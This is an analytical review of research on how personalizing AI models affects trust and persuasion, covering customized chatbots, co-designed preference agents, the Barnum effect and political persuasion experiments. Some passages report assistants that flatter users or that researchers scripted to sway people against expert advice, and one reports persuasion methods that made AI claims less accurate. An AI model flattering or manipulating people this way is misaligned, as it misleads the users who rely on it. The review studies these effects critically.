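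The result is not evidence of overreliance, because users can forgive only the failures they notice, and they can avoid acting on those. Suppose two people each receive 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Ana notices 18 of the mistakes, forgives them and corrects them. Ben notices only six and is furious about every one. Ben is less forgiving, but he could act on the 14 mistakes he missed, while Ana missed only two.

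| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes noticed | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Reaction | Forgiving | Angry |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 14 |
| Overreliance | 10% | 70% |

A questionnaire about forgiveness would make Ana look like the one with the problem, but Ben is far more likely to put a wrong figure in a report.

Forgiveness could still lead to overtrust later. Ana might decide that half of the mistakes she noticed were her own fault, because her instructions were unclear, and leave them out when she judges the assistant. She would then count nine errors instead of 18 and believe the assistant was 91% accurate, when the true figure is 80%. People who wrote the instructions have more reason to blame themselves than people who didn't. Researchers could test this by asking participants, after a failure, to estimate the chatbot's accuracy as well as say how they feel about it.

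*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, did measure whether they missed its mistakes. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. When it was wrong, each additional unit of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of reaching the right answer, enough to lower a one-in-three chance to about 26%. The study did not randomly assign trust, so people who trusted chatbots more may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew. But using a similar measure on customizers and a yoked control group would show whether customization makes people miss more mistakes.

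### Writing rules for one's own assistant

Outside the laboratory, people more often customize an assistant to get work done than to change its appearance. In the survey by Skjuve and colleagues, 24% of customizers wanted more trust and reliability, and another 19% wanted more pushback. Those who wanted pushback asked the AI to be blunt, point out weak arguments or hold them to their goals, and several complained that the standard version flattered them. These users were trying to protect themselves from sycophancy. If their instructions work, customization could reduce overtrust, because an assistant that objects to a bad idea gives its user a reason to reconsider.

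The instructions may not work, however. One person who told a chatbot to stop agreeing with everything found it "quite resistant to my instructions". That user could see the failure, but an instruction to use only reliable sources can fail without any visible sign, and a user who assumes the assistant is following it may stop checking.

Skjuve and colleagues use the term "pseudo-autonomy" for the feeling of shaping an AI whose important behaviour remains under the company's control. A user can choose the tone and write rules, but the company trains the model, sets its limits and adds other instructions. The user may also find it hard to tell which behaviour comes from her settings. The confidence that some people gained from setting their own rules is justified only to the extent that the rules make the answers more accurate.

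Even an instruction that helps a little can encourage too much trust. Suppose our bookkeeper's assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and she tells it to say when it is unsure. It marks ten answers as uncertain, and four of them are wrong. Of the 90 unmarked answers, 16 are wrong, so these are about 82% accurate. The instruction has helped, because the marked answers are wrong more often. But if she assumes that an answer without a warning is 95% likely to be right, her calibration gap on the unmarked answers is 13 points. Before she gave the instruction, she had no such reason to trust any particular answer.

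About 70% of survey respondents had revised their settings after trying them out, so they had noticed some of the assistant's faults. Trial and error should work well for faults that are easy to see, such as long-winded answers or a grating tone. It is less useful for catching plausible false statements, because users who don't recognize an error have no reason to change their settings. Fixing many visible faults could even make the assistant seem more reliable than it is.

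About 41% of people involved the AI in the customization, for instance by having it review their instructions, and one reasoned that it knew more about itself than they did. A chatbot can improve the wording of an instruction, but its approval is poor evidence that it will follow the instruction. Other people kept the AI out of the process because they didn't want it to influence the result.

*Generative Confidants* studied 24 people who regularly turned to AI for emotional support, using two weeks of diary entries followed by interviews. These participants also gave their control over the conversation, and the familiarity that came from personalization, as reasons for trusting the AI. The researchers thought the AI's personal, positive and persuasive language encouraged some of this trust and made it harder for participants to remember that they were talking to a machine. The study had no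 comparison group and did not check the AI's advice, so it can suggest how trust develops but not whether it was excessive.

Not everyone who customizes an assistant comes to see it as a friend, or even as a different system. One person in Skjuve and colleagues' survey made the AI colder to feel more in control. Another said that the same system lay beneath whatever shell they had created. Users who ask for warmth may be taking a greater risk, since training a model to be warm can make it less accurate.

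### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, came closer to comparing trust with accuracy. They surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot a few months earlier. The main analysis covered 116 people who regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT and rated each on five-point scales.

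| Average rating (out of 5) | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| False or made-up answers noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Caution about false answers | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The differences in trust, false answers and privacy were statistically significant, while those in caution and usefulness were not.

ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, and the university's chatbot used the same model by default, through Microsoft's cloud service. Users of the university's version could switch to other models, and 41% of the 116 had done so, but the same differences appeared among the 68 who never had. The university had added its logo and colours, a display of the remaining monthly allowance, and a setting that made answers less random. It had also left out the warning that ChatGPT shows beneath the chat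 box, and told users about possible errors only on the login page.

Hannig and colleagues tested both systems on 50 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the university's chatbot was worse. On a separate test of 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was slightly better at recognizing false answers (71.9% correct, compared with 70.1% for ChatGPT). Neither result supports the users' impression that the university's chatbot made things up less often.

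That impression may still have been an honest report of their experience. The university's chatbot had existed for only a few months, while people could have noticed ChatGPT's mistakes for over two years, including those of older, less accurate models. They used the university's version mostly for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private matters as well. ChatGPT could also search the web and read uploaded files, so it could make mistakes on more kinds of tasks. Hannig and colleagues found that current frequency of use didn't explain the difference, but that check doesn't account for the earlier years of use or the variety of tasks.

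Self-selection could explain much of the difference in trust. Someone who is happy with ChatGPT has little reason to take up a second chatbot with fewer features, so the 116 probably included many people who already had doubts about ChatGPT. One wrote that they always used the university's chatbot when worried about privacy. Hannig and colleagues also compared 70 people who regularly used only the university's chatbot with 217 who regularly used only ChatGPT. These groups did not differ significantly in trust, but they still differed in privacy concerns and in false answers noticed. Self-selection may affect this comparison too, because people who use just one system have probably settled on one they trust. The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings, because everyone rated the university's chatbot first.

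Some of the extra trust was probably deserved. The university kept chats out of model training and processed the data within the EU, so users had reason to think its chatbot would serve their interests better. The trust score averaged four items, only one of which concerned performance. If users had rated the two systems' performance identically, a difference of 0.69 points on each of the other three items would have produced the overall difference of 0.52. Users could therefore have given the university's chatbot a higher trust score without overestimating its accuracy.

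Skjuve and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that being able to customize an AI increases trust, but its users hadn't customized anything. The university had adapted the chatbot to itself, not to individual users, with a fixed instruction that users couldn't change. The findings are therefore about trust in a familiar institution's version of a product. However, trust in the university did not explain the preference between the two chatbots. People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, by about the same amount.

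## Agents designed with the people they represent

Some agents act on a user's behalf, for example by choosing her electricity tariff or taking her place in a survey. Such an agent is accurate if it chooses or answers as she would have. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, argues that involving people in the design of an agent may lead them to trust it more than they should, even though they seem ideally placed to check its answers, since nobody knows their opinions better.

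Michael Fell of University College London worked with 12 people in the UK to design agents that would state their views on home energy. Few people have firm opinions about electricity tariffs, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is reporting a person's preference or helping to form it.

### Building the agents

Participants first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, running in Microsoft Copilot, turned each person's answers into a written description. In a video interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added things they wanted the agent to know, such as health problems and family responsibilities; one woman said she "would rather be cold and have beautiful windows".

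They then tested the agents on up to three scenarios. In one, a supplier offered a third off the annual bill to households that accepted limits on their electricity between 4 and 7pm on winter weekdays, which left enough power for lights and a fridge but not a cooker. Another was about whether households on certain benefits should get a discounted "social tariff" for energy. Participants gave their own answer, and Fell then showed them the agent's. If the two clearly differed, Copilot revised the description to reflect what the participant had said, and the agent answered again if there was time.

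In a later survey, participants responded to five new scenarios set in 2035, and their agents answered the same questions separately. Participants had not seen their agents' new answers when they rated whether their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed.

### Answers to new scenarios

On the new scenarios, agreement between the agents and their participants ranged from complete to almost none. The agents also differed from the participants as a group.

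| | Participants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither support nor oppose" | Sometimes chose it | Never chose it |
| Strength of opinion | More often "somewhat" | More often "strongly" |
| Discount requested from a school selling solar power (0 to 10p) | Varied widely | Close to the middle of the scale |
| Typical reasons | Family members, routines and particular situations | Principles such as choice and transparency |

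Participants and agents took strongly opposing positions on a proposal only once, but milder disagreements were common. One scenario proposed charging all electric cars 25% more slowly during long periods of low renewable generation. Whenever a participant and an agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the participant against. Participants worried that they might need the car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the grid. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents had only general information about each person.

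The agents matched people best on questions where people agreed with one another, such as whether households should be able to pay to avoid a blackout. This is weak evidence that the descriptions worked, because an agent with no description would do well on those questions too:

match rate without a description = share of people who hold the model's usual view

If 90% of people oppose a proposal and the model usually opposes it, an agent that knows nothing about its user will be right up to 90% of the time, but only half the time if people are evenly split. To find out whether a description of the user helps, a researcher would have to compare an agent that has one with this baseline.

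Fell suggests that the agents resembled one another because of the model's training. Much of the text it learned from has similar origins, and developers then train models to sound helpful and reasonable, which may discourage indecision. In the interviews, Fell instructed the agents to include hesitations and contradictions if the person thought that way, but the agents always reached a decision. One participant, who described her view of the budget tariff as "50/50", got an agent that would allow it as long as the terms were clear.

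Users can't see these patterns, because each sees only her own agent. A government that polled such agents about slower car charging could find more support than exists among the people they represent, even if most of those people were happy with their agents.

### A correction that went too far

One participant opposed a social tariff in the interview, but the agent supported it. Agents switched to opposing social tariffs only when the description specifically stated that the person preferred other ways of helping people who struggle with their bills. With that statement added, this agent opposed the tariff too, and the participant could reasonably conclude that it had learned.

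The later survey described a different proposal, in which households on benefits would get a 20% lower price cap if they let their supplier control when their heating ran. The agent opposed it, again citing a preference for other kinds of support. The participant neither supported nor opposed it.

The correction may have been too specific, turning one remark into a fixed rule. The participant's opinion may also have changed, or details of the new proposal may have made it more acceptable. In any case, the agents never chose "neither", so this one would probably have been wrong whichever side it took.

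The method for correcting agents made this kind of problem hard to find. When an answer didn't match, Fell asked Copilot to find the cause and suggested that information in the description might be missing, unclear or conflicting, but not that the model might favour social tariffs regardless of the description. One participant, whose agent had strayed off topic, similarly thought it was "just a matter of making sure it knows me well enough".

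### The overtrust engine

Fell uses the term "overtrust engine" for several influences that together may have made participants too confident in their agents. Participants had tested their agents on only a few questions and usually saw the problems fixed. They may also have mistaken general answers for personal ones, hoped that their own work would succeed, and approved of answers that made them look good.

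The testing alone could have misled a careful person. Suppose an agent gives the user's answer to 60% of new questions. It has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of matching her answers on three in a row. But if she corrects the description after every mismatch until the answer matches, she will always finish with three matches out of three, however poor the agent is on other questions. Even three matches without corrections would be weak evidence, because an agent that matches her only 37% of the time will get three in a row about once in 20 attempts.

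Software developers avoid this problem by testing a model on questions they didn't use to improve it. Fell's later survey was a test of this kind, but participants didn't see the results. So their high opinion of the agents may have been a reasonable conclusion from unrepresentative evidence.

### Thirty-nine identical personality sketches

Fell suggests that the Barnum effect led participants to mistake general answers for personal ones. People tend to accept a general description as accurate when they are told it is about them. For example, an agent's answer that a scheme should be transparent and give people a choice will sound right to almost anyone.

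In the classic demonstration, *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book. Of the 39 students, 38 marked the statement "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true.

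The students rated both the questionnaire, as a test of personality, and the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Rating | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who gave it to the test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 13 |
| Students who gave it to the sketch | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 16 |

On average, students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no detectable relationship with their ratings of the test. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. If people judge agents the same way, a user could notice several wrong answers and still think highly of the agent that gave them.

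Forer had no comparison group of students who knew the sketch was general. Later researchers added one, according to the review *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985). In a 1972 experiment, people rated a general profile as more accurate when they believed it was written for them than when they believed it described people in general. Most later studies found the same, although two found no significant difference. People also accepted favourable profiles more readily than unfavourable ones. It made no clear difference whether they thought a computer or a person had scored the test.

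Dickson and Kelly point out that many such statements do fit the people who accept them, even if they fit everyone else too, so accepting them isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility. In one experiment, students rated a general profile as more accurate but less individual than one based on their real test results. An agent with bland opinions might similarly get better ratings than one that tried to capture a person's quirks and got some of them wrong.

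The Barnum effect could easily explain why Fell's participants liked the agents' reasons, which tended to be general. It is less convincing as an explanation of why they would approve of an agent that takes the wrong side on a specific proposal, and in the interviews, participants often noticed when this happened. They also toned down some of the flattering statements in their descriptions. One said she wasn't sure she was "calm and emotionally stable".

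Fell could have tested this explanation by showing people answers from their own agent and from someone else's, without saying which was which. If participants had rated both equally highly, the personal details would have had little to do with their approval.

### Invented predictions from an AI

People also find invented AI predictions about themselves convincing. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played a game in which they invested $10,000 of virtual money over ten rounds. The researchers promised them personal predictions based on astrology, personality psychology and AI, but had written all the predictions in advance. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the rest read that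 they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

For women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in the analysis, the estimated validity rating of the favourable AI prediction was 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The astrological prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality-based one scored about the same as the AI's. Whether a prediction was favourable mattered more than whether it came from AI or astrology. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, which puts the unfavourable AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale.

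Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI's, and took this as a sign that people can be superstitious about AI. But the predictions were almost the same apart from their opening lines, so someone who thought of herself as a rational investor had good reason to agree with all three predictions.

The experiment had no group that knew the predictions were general, so it can't show how much of their appeal came from seeming personal. The researchers also didn't compare the predictions with how people had played the game, and some people described as rational probably had played rationally. The ratings show that people can find an AI's statements about them convincing without any evidence that it has analysed them. The study did not test whether this would have led them to invest differently.

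### Moving towards the agent's view

Fell noticed that participants were excited when their agents matched them and disappointed when they didn't. This may have made the matches more memorable. The IKEA effect could have contributed, since participants had helped build the agents, but Fell did not measure whether they felt ownership.

Some also seemed to prefer an answer that showed them in a better light. One participant wanted the social tariff to offer cheaper electricity at certain times of day, partly because this might discourage people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent instead pointed out that some households would find it hard to change when they used electricity. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

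Fell suggests that social desirability, the wish to appear in a good light, may explain this reaction, but the participant may also have found the agent's point persuasive. Another man thought he opposed automatic control of his appliances until his agent's answer helped him realize that he objected only to someone else controlling them.

A user and an agent can come to agree because the agent changes, the user changes, or both do. Suppose they disagree on four of ten questions. The user adopts the agent's answer to two of them and corrects the agent on the other two. They now agree on all ten, although the agent predicted only six of the answers she would have given on her own. If she judges the agent by their final agreement, she will overestimate how well it can predict her answers.

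Even an invented description can influence how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as high or low in dominance and liking for change. Those described as high later rated themselves higher on both traits. It is unclear whether they also behaved differently.

### Settings that do nothing

Participants could see that their corrections had changed the agent, and this sense of control may itself have satisfied them. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which only showed posts at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

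As with customized chatbots, users who blame themselves for an agent's mistakes may not trust it any less, and they may expect one more correction to fix the problem.

A team that included Vaccaro tested the effect on satisfaction again and found it was much smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had a placebo slider that selected them at random. The rest had either no setting or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

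In the earlier study, a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest estimated difference between any two groups was 0.13 points, and the true difference could have been zero. One reason the results differed may be that the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts even when it chose them at random, which may have been a real benefit. In the new study, people could see more posts by scrolling.

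Only 28% of the people with a placebo slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimated that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and that this feeling slightly increased satisfaction. Having a slider without using it did not make people more satisfied. But participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for several.

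*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to get a good outcome. If co-design increases trust, having a say is probably not the main reason. Fell's participants also had some real control, because their corrections often improved the agent's answer to the question they were working on. If they made a mistake, it was assuming that the improvement would carry over to other questions.

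### Whether co-design caused the trust

Fell's study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that co-design increased trust. Almost all participants liked the first description before they had corrected anything, and most had begun the interview with a positive view of being represented by an AI. Of the 36 people invited, all of whom had expressed interest beforehand, 12 completed the study, so the participants were probably more enthusiastic than most people.

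Fell's participants may also have been polite, because the researcher asking how well the agents had turned out had built them with the participants. Correcting a face detector made people trust it less, but that system never learned from their corrections. Fell's participants could often see an immediate improvement, and one was impressed by how much better her agent's answer was after a single change.

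Twelve people are also too few to show how common such approval is. Even if they had been a random sample, 10 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 52% to 98%. Fell presents the numbers only as a description of this group.

A more basic difficulty is that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift, as Fell acknowledges. If participants had answered the new scenarios twice, some of their own answers would probably have changed. A fairer measure would take this into account:

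relative agreement = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with herself

If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked a question again, and her agent matches her 60% of the time, the agent's relative agreement is 75%. Fell didn't ask participants the same questions twice, so some of the mismatches may be due to participants changing their minds. But that can't explain why the agents never chose "neither", or why they resembled one another so closely.

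It is also hard to say how much participants overestimated their agents, because Fell did not ask them to predict how many of the new scenarios the agent would answer as they did. In the interviews, a few gave figures from about 75% to 99% for how well the agent had captured them, while others said only that it had done well.

A stronger study would randomly assign some people to help design their agents and give others agents based only on the survey. Both groups would predict how many of their agent's answers to ten new questions would match their own, and the researchers would count the matches. Suppose the people who helped design their agents expected nine matches and got seven, while the others expected seven and got six. Co-design would have made the agents more accurate but also increased the overestimate from one answer to two.

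## Advice framed around the user's background

An assistant that knows something about its user can draw on it to explain things. If our bookkeeper keeps bees and asks about depreciation, the assistant might compare the firm's van to a hive that wears out a little every season. Apart from the comparison, she gets the same explanation as anyone else. Communication researchers call this contextualization. ChatGPT and Claude, which can store a user's occupation and interests, already do it.

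Framing advice around the user's background, or contextualization, could raise trust because people may take a familiar-sounding message as a sign of a reliable source. It could also make an explanation easier to follow, and so easier to judge. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether contextualization makes people more willing to side with an AI against experts. The study found no sign that it did, and contextualization made the AI less persuasive when its tone was neutral.

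### The Harborview flood barrier

The 407 participants, all from the UK, read about Harborview, a city that Yazan and colleagues invented so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. Harborview's flooding was getting worse, and the city was considering StormShield, a system of barriers that adjust themselves when sensors predict a sudden change in water level. Experts had identified the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

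Participants then asked questions of an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had written its arguments in advance and used the same ones for everyone. They told the assistant not to contradict the experts openly or recommend a decision, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. The assistant had no information about how the participant had voted.

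The versions of the assistant differed only in presentation. The plain version answered in one sentence, explained the answer in three bullet points and closed with encouragement. The warm version also praised the question and used emojis. The contextualized version said it would explain the answer based on the participant's background, then used analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. A fourth version was both warm and contextualized. Participants noticed the differences. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they agreed that the assistant had used their background, they averaged 5.6 in the contextualized groups and 3.9 in the others.

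After the conversation, participants voted on the budget and rated the experts again.

| Assistant | Confidence in experts before | Confidence after | Average drop | Approvers who changed to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, with background | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, no background | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) |
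| Warm, with background | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The plain, neutral assistant shifted people's confidence the most. Adding either references to the participant's background or a warm tone made it about 7 points less persuasive. Adding both brought most of the effect back, and the remaining difference from the plain version, about 3 points, could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues measured how much the effect of one cue depended on the other:

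interaction = effect of background references with warmth − their effect without warmth

= (8.2 − 4.0) − (4.4 − 11.5) = 11.3 points

The interaction was statistically significant, as were the losses from each cue alone. But averaged across warm and neutral tones, contextualization changed the drop in confidence by only −1.7 points (95% CI: −6.4 to 2.9).

The 7-point losses are probably overestimates. The researchers calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 9.5 points from one cue, or an interaction of about 13 points. A study too small to detect an effect reliably tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. Another experiment of the same size could well find no loss. It could also find a gain with a warm assistant, since the estimated benefit of contextualization there was 4 points and could have been as high as 11.

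### No more trust

Neither contextualization nor warmth detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant. Participants who talked to a contextualized assistant trusted it no more than the others did, even though they knew in advance that it would use their background and then saw it do so. In the 2007 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, however, people trusted an on-screen agent more when they believed that it suited them. The results may differ because of what participants thought the personal details were for. People who hear that a system will pick the most suitable agent have a reason to expect a better one, but an analogy from gardening gives them no reason to think that an assistant understands flood barriers.

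The questions about trust may also have missed the belief that matters for calibration, because nobody estimated how likely the assistant's arguments were to be right. Yazan and colleagues measured what they called emotional trust by asking whether participants felt secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. They measured what they called competent trust by asking whether participants agreed that the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity, but a person can be honest and still be wrong about floods.

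Participants' trust again did not always match their behaviour. Those who scored higher on competent trust were more likely to reject the budget, as one would expect. But those who said they were more familiar with AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", had lower competent trust and were still more likely to reject it. They may have found the assistant's arguments convincing despite having less trust in its competence, or overrated their ability to judge those arguments. Familiarity was self-rated, so the scores may partly measure confidence. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so some may have trusted the assistant more because they had just followed its advice.

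### Why personal references might weaken an argument

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references diluted the arguments. In psychology, the dilution effect is people's tendency to give relevant details less weight when irrelevant ones are present. Contextualized answers averaged about 119 words and the others about 98, and the added analogies contained no information about the budget.

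This fits research on AI persuasion in politics, where messages packed with information work best. Dilution could explain why the neutral assistant became less persuasive, but not why the warm one didn't, since contextualization added just as many words to its answers. Within each group, people who got longer answers were also not noticeably harder or easier to persuade.

Another possibility is that praise and personal references made the assistant's attempt to persuade people too obvious, but then the assistant that used both should have done worst, and it did better than those that used only one. People do seem to discount a chatbot that they suspect of an agenda, though being friendly is a much weaker sign of one than being partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less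 persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

The researchers also propose that people wanted accuracy for this task and listened more to an assistant that seemed cold but competent. Emojis, for example, can make a writer seem less competent in formal settings. Competent trust was slightly higher for the plain assistant (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.8 or 4.9 for the rest), but the difference was not significant. Like the other two accounts, this one doesn't explain why adding a second cue would help.

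Only one of the explanations from Yazan and colleagues predicts the whole pattern. People may expect a cheerful assistant to bring up their hobbies, but find it odd when a businesslike one does. Brandt and Wang similarly suggest that shifts in style made their chatbot seem incoherent. Yazan and colleagues' explanation remains a guess because they didn't ask participants whether the answers seemed natural, relevant or manipulative.

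### Deference without a right answer

The assistant had a large effect on decisions whatever its style. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after the conversation. Only 11 of the 116 who first rejected it switched to approving it. The share of approvers who reversed ranged from 54% to 60% across the four versions, a difference well within what chance could produce.

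Across the warm and neutral versions, 55% of approvers reversed their decision with a contextualized assistant and 59% without one. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the underlying counts runs from about 15 points fewer reversals with contextualization to 8 points more. A large increase in reliance is therefore unlikely, but the experiment would probably not have detected an increase of 5 points.

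The cues changed people's confidence in the experts but not their votes, perhaps because a shift of a few points in confidence is too small to change many yes-or-no decisions. The vote also had no consequences, so participants had little reason to think hard about it.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert, even without personalization. Other experiments clearly show that people often follow an unpersonalized chatbot, but this one compared the AI with the experts on unequal terms. The experts made their case once, in writing, whereas the assistant came afterwards, answered questions and kept encouraging people to reconsider. The experiment also had no group that voted again without talking to the assistant, and no group whose assistant defended the experts. Some participants may have changed their vote because being asked again suggested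 that they should.

The experiment also can't show overtrust, because the question had no right answer. The researchers deliberately kept the experts and the assistant from making factual claims that anyone could check, so that accuracy wouldn't affect the results. Whether 166 people corrected a mistake or made one depends on whether the budget was too big or about right.

### Persuading voters with personal details

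Most experiments on personalized AI persuasion concern politics, where there is usually no correct opinion, so they have the same limitation. Some are much larger, though. The experiments also differ in what information the AI had about the people it tried to persuade.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of personalization. In the study, 900 people held short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side, against either GPT-4 or another person. The researchers gave some opponents of each kind the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and told GPT-4 to use this information "astutely".

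Compared with a human opponent who had no personal information, GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81%. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not a significant difference from the human. Dividing one result by the other gives the apparent effect of the facts:

1.81 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.49, or 49% higher odds

The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The correct figure is P = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. GPT-4 with personal information still beat human opponents, but the experiment doesn't establish that the information was the reason.

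The size of the uncertainty is easier to see as a share of debates. Salvi and colleagues convert odds in this way:

share of unequal comparisons won = odds ratio ÷ (1 + odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 1.81 means that when personalized GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. By the same conversion, personalized GPT-4 would beat the ordinary version about 60% of the time, but the true figure could be between 49% and 69%, a range that includes both no effect and a large one. Human opponents who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't, and GPT-4's writing style was much the same with or without the facts.

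In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) gave their AI more relevant information: which candidate each voter preferred and how strongly, how likely they were to vote, which issue mattered most to them and, in their own words, why. Yazan and colleagues report that an analysis of earlier conversations had found personalization to be the most effective persuasive strategy. But the AI may have personalized more when voters said more about themselves, and those voters may have been easier to persuade anyway.

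A fourth experiment, before Poland's 2025 presidential election, included a proper comparison group, which talked to an AI that had none of this information and strict instructions not to adapt its arguments to the voter. Lin and colleagues measured preference between Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski on a 100-point scale, and compared people whose AI supported Nawrocki with people whose AI supported Trzaskowski.

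| Version of the AI | Difference in preference produced by the two AIs |
|---|---|
| Personalized, with facts | 9.9 points |
| Not personalized | 8.4 points |
| Told to avoid facts and evidence | 2.2 points |

Facts and evidence mattered far more than personalization, which accounted for a gain of 1.6 points that was not significant (p = .487). The true effect of personalization could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 6.

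The results on turnout were less consistent. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the personalized AI that backed him raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to the AI that backed his opponent, while the non-personalized version had no such effect. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the pattern was reversed, though not significantly. With this many comparisons, one was fairly likely to stand out by chance.

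The Polish experiment also measured trust in AI technology generally, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people who talked to the AI that backed Trzaskowski, trust was 3 points lower without personalization, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .061). With the AI that backed Nawrocki, it was 1.7 points lower. When the researchers had another AI rate the accuracy of the claims out of 100, the non-personalized AIs scored about 1.5 points lower. If the difference in trust is real, the personalized AIs' greater accuracy may justify part of it.

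### An effect of half a point

An experiment with 76,977 people in the UK gives the most precise estimate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and personalized them in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model a participant's initial opinion on the issue, from 0 to 100, and the participant's written explanation of it. In the second, they trained the model on earlier conversations along with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and ideology. In the third, they trained a separate model to predict, from the same details, which of several replies would persuade that person most.

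On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three personalization methods added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence produced a total shift of 10.6 points, 2.3 more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the average gain from personalization was roughly the same as the difference associated with one or two extra claims.

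Most experiments are far too small to detect an effect of this size. If opinions varied as much as they did in the Harborview experiment, a researcher would need nearly 50,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.43-point difference. The smaller studies therefore don't really conflict with the large one. Lin's estimate of 1.6 points is compatible with an effect of zero, half a point, or several points.

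Persuasiveness is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the British experiment, the methods that most increased persuasion, including telling the models to provide facts, also made their claims less accurate. Being persuaded more by less accurate claims is closer to overtrust than anything in the personalization results, but the effect came from the amount of apparent evidence, which any user would receive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* used the same information-heavy approach and found that the AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

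Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to particular groups were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had earlier found no benefit from tailoring messages to people's demographics. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against reading too much into that result. They argued that tailoring a message to a trait the person doesn't care about shouldn't help, and that personality or moral values might be a better basis than age or education.

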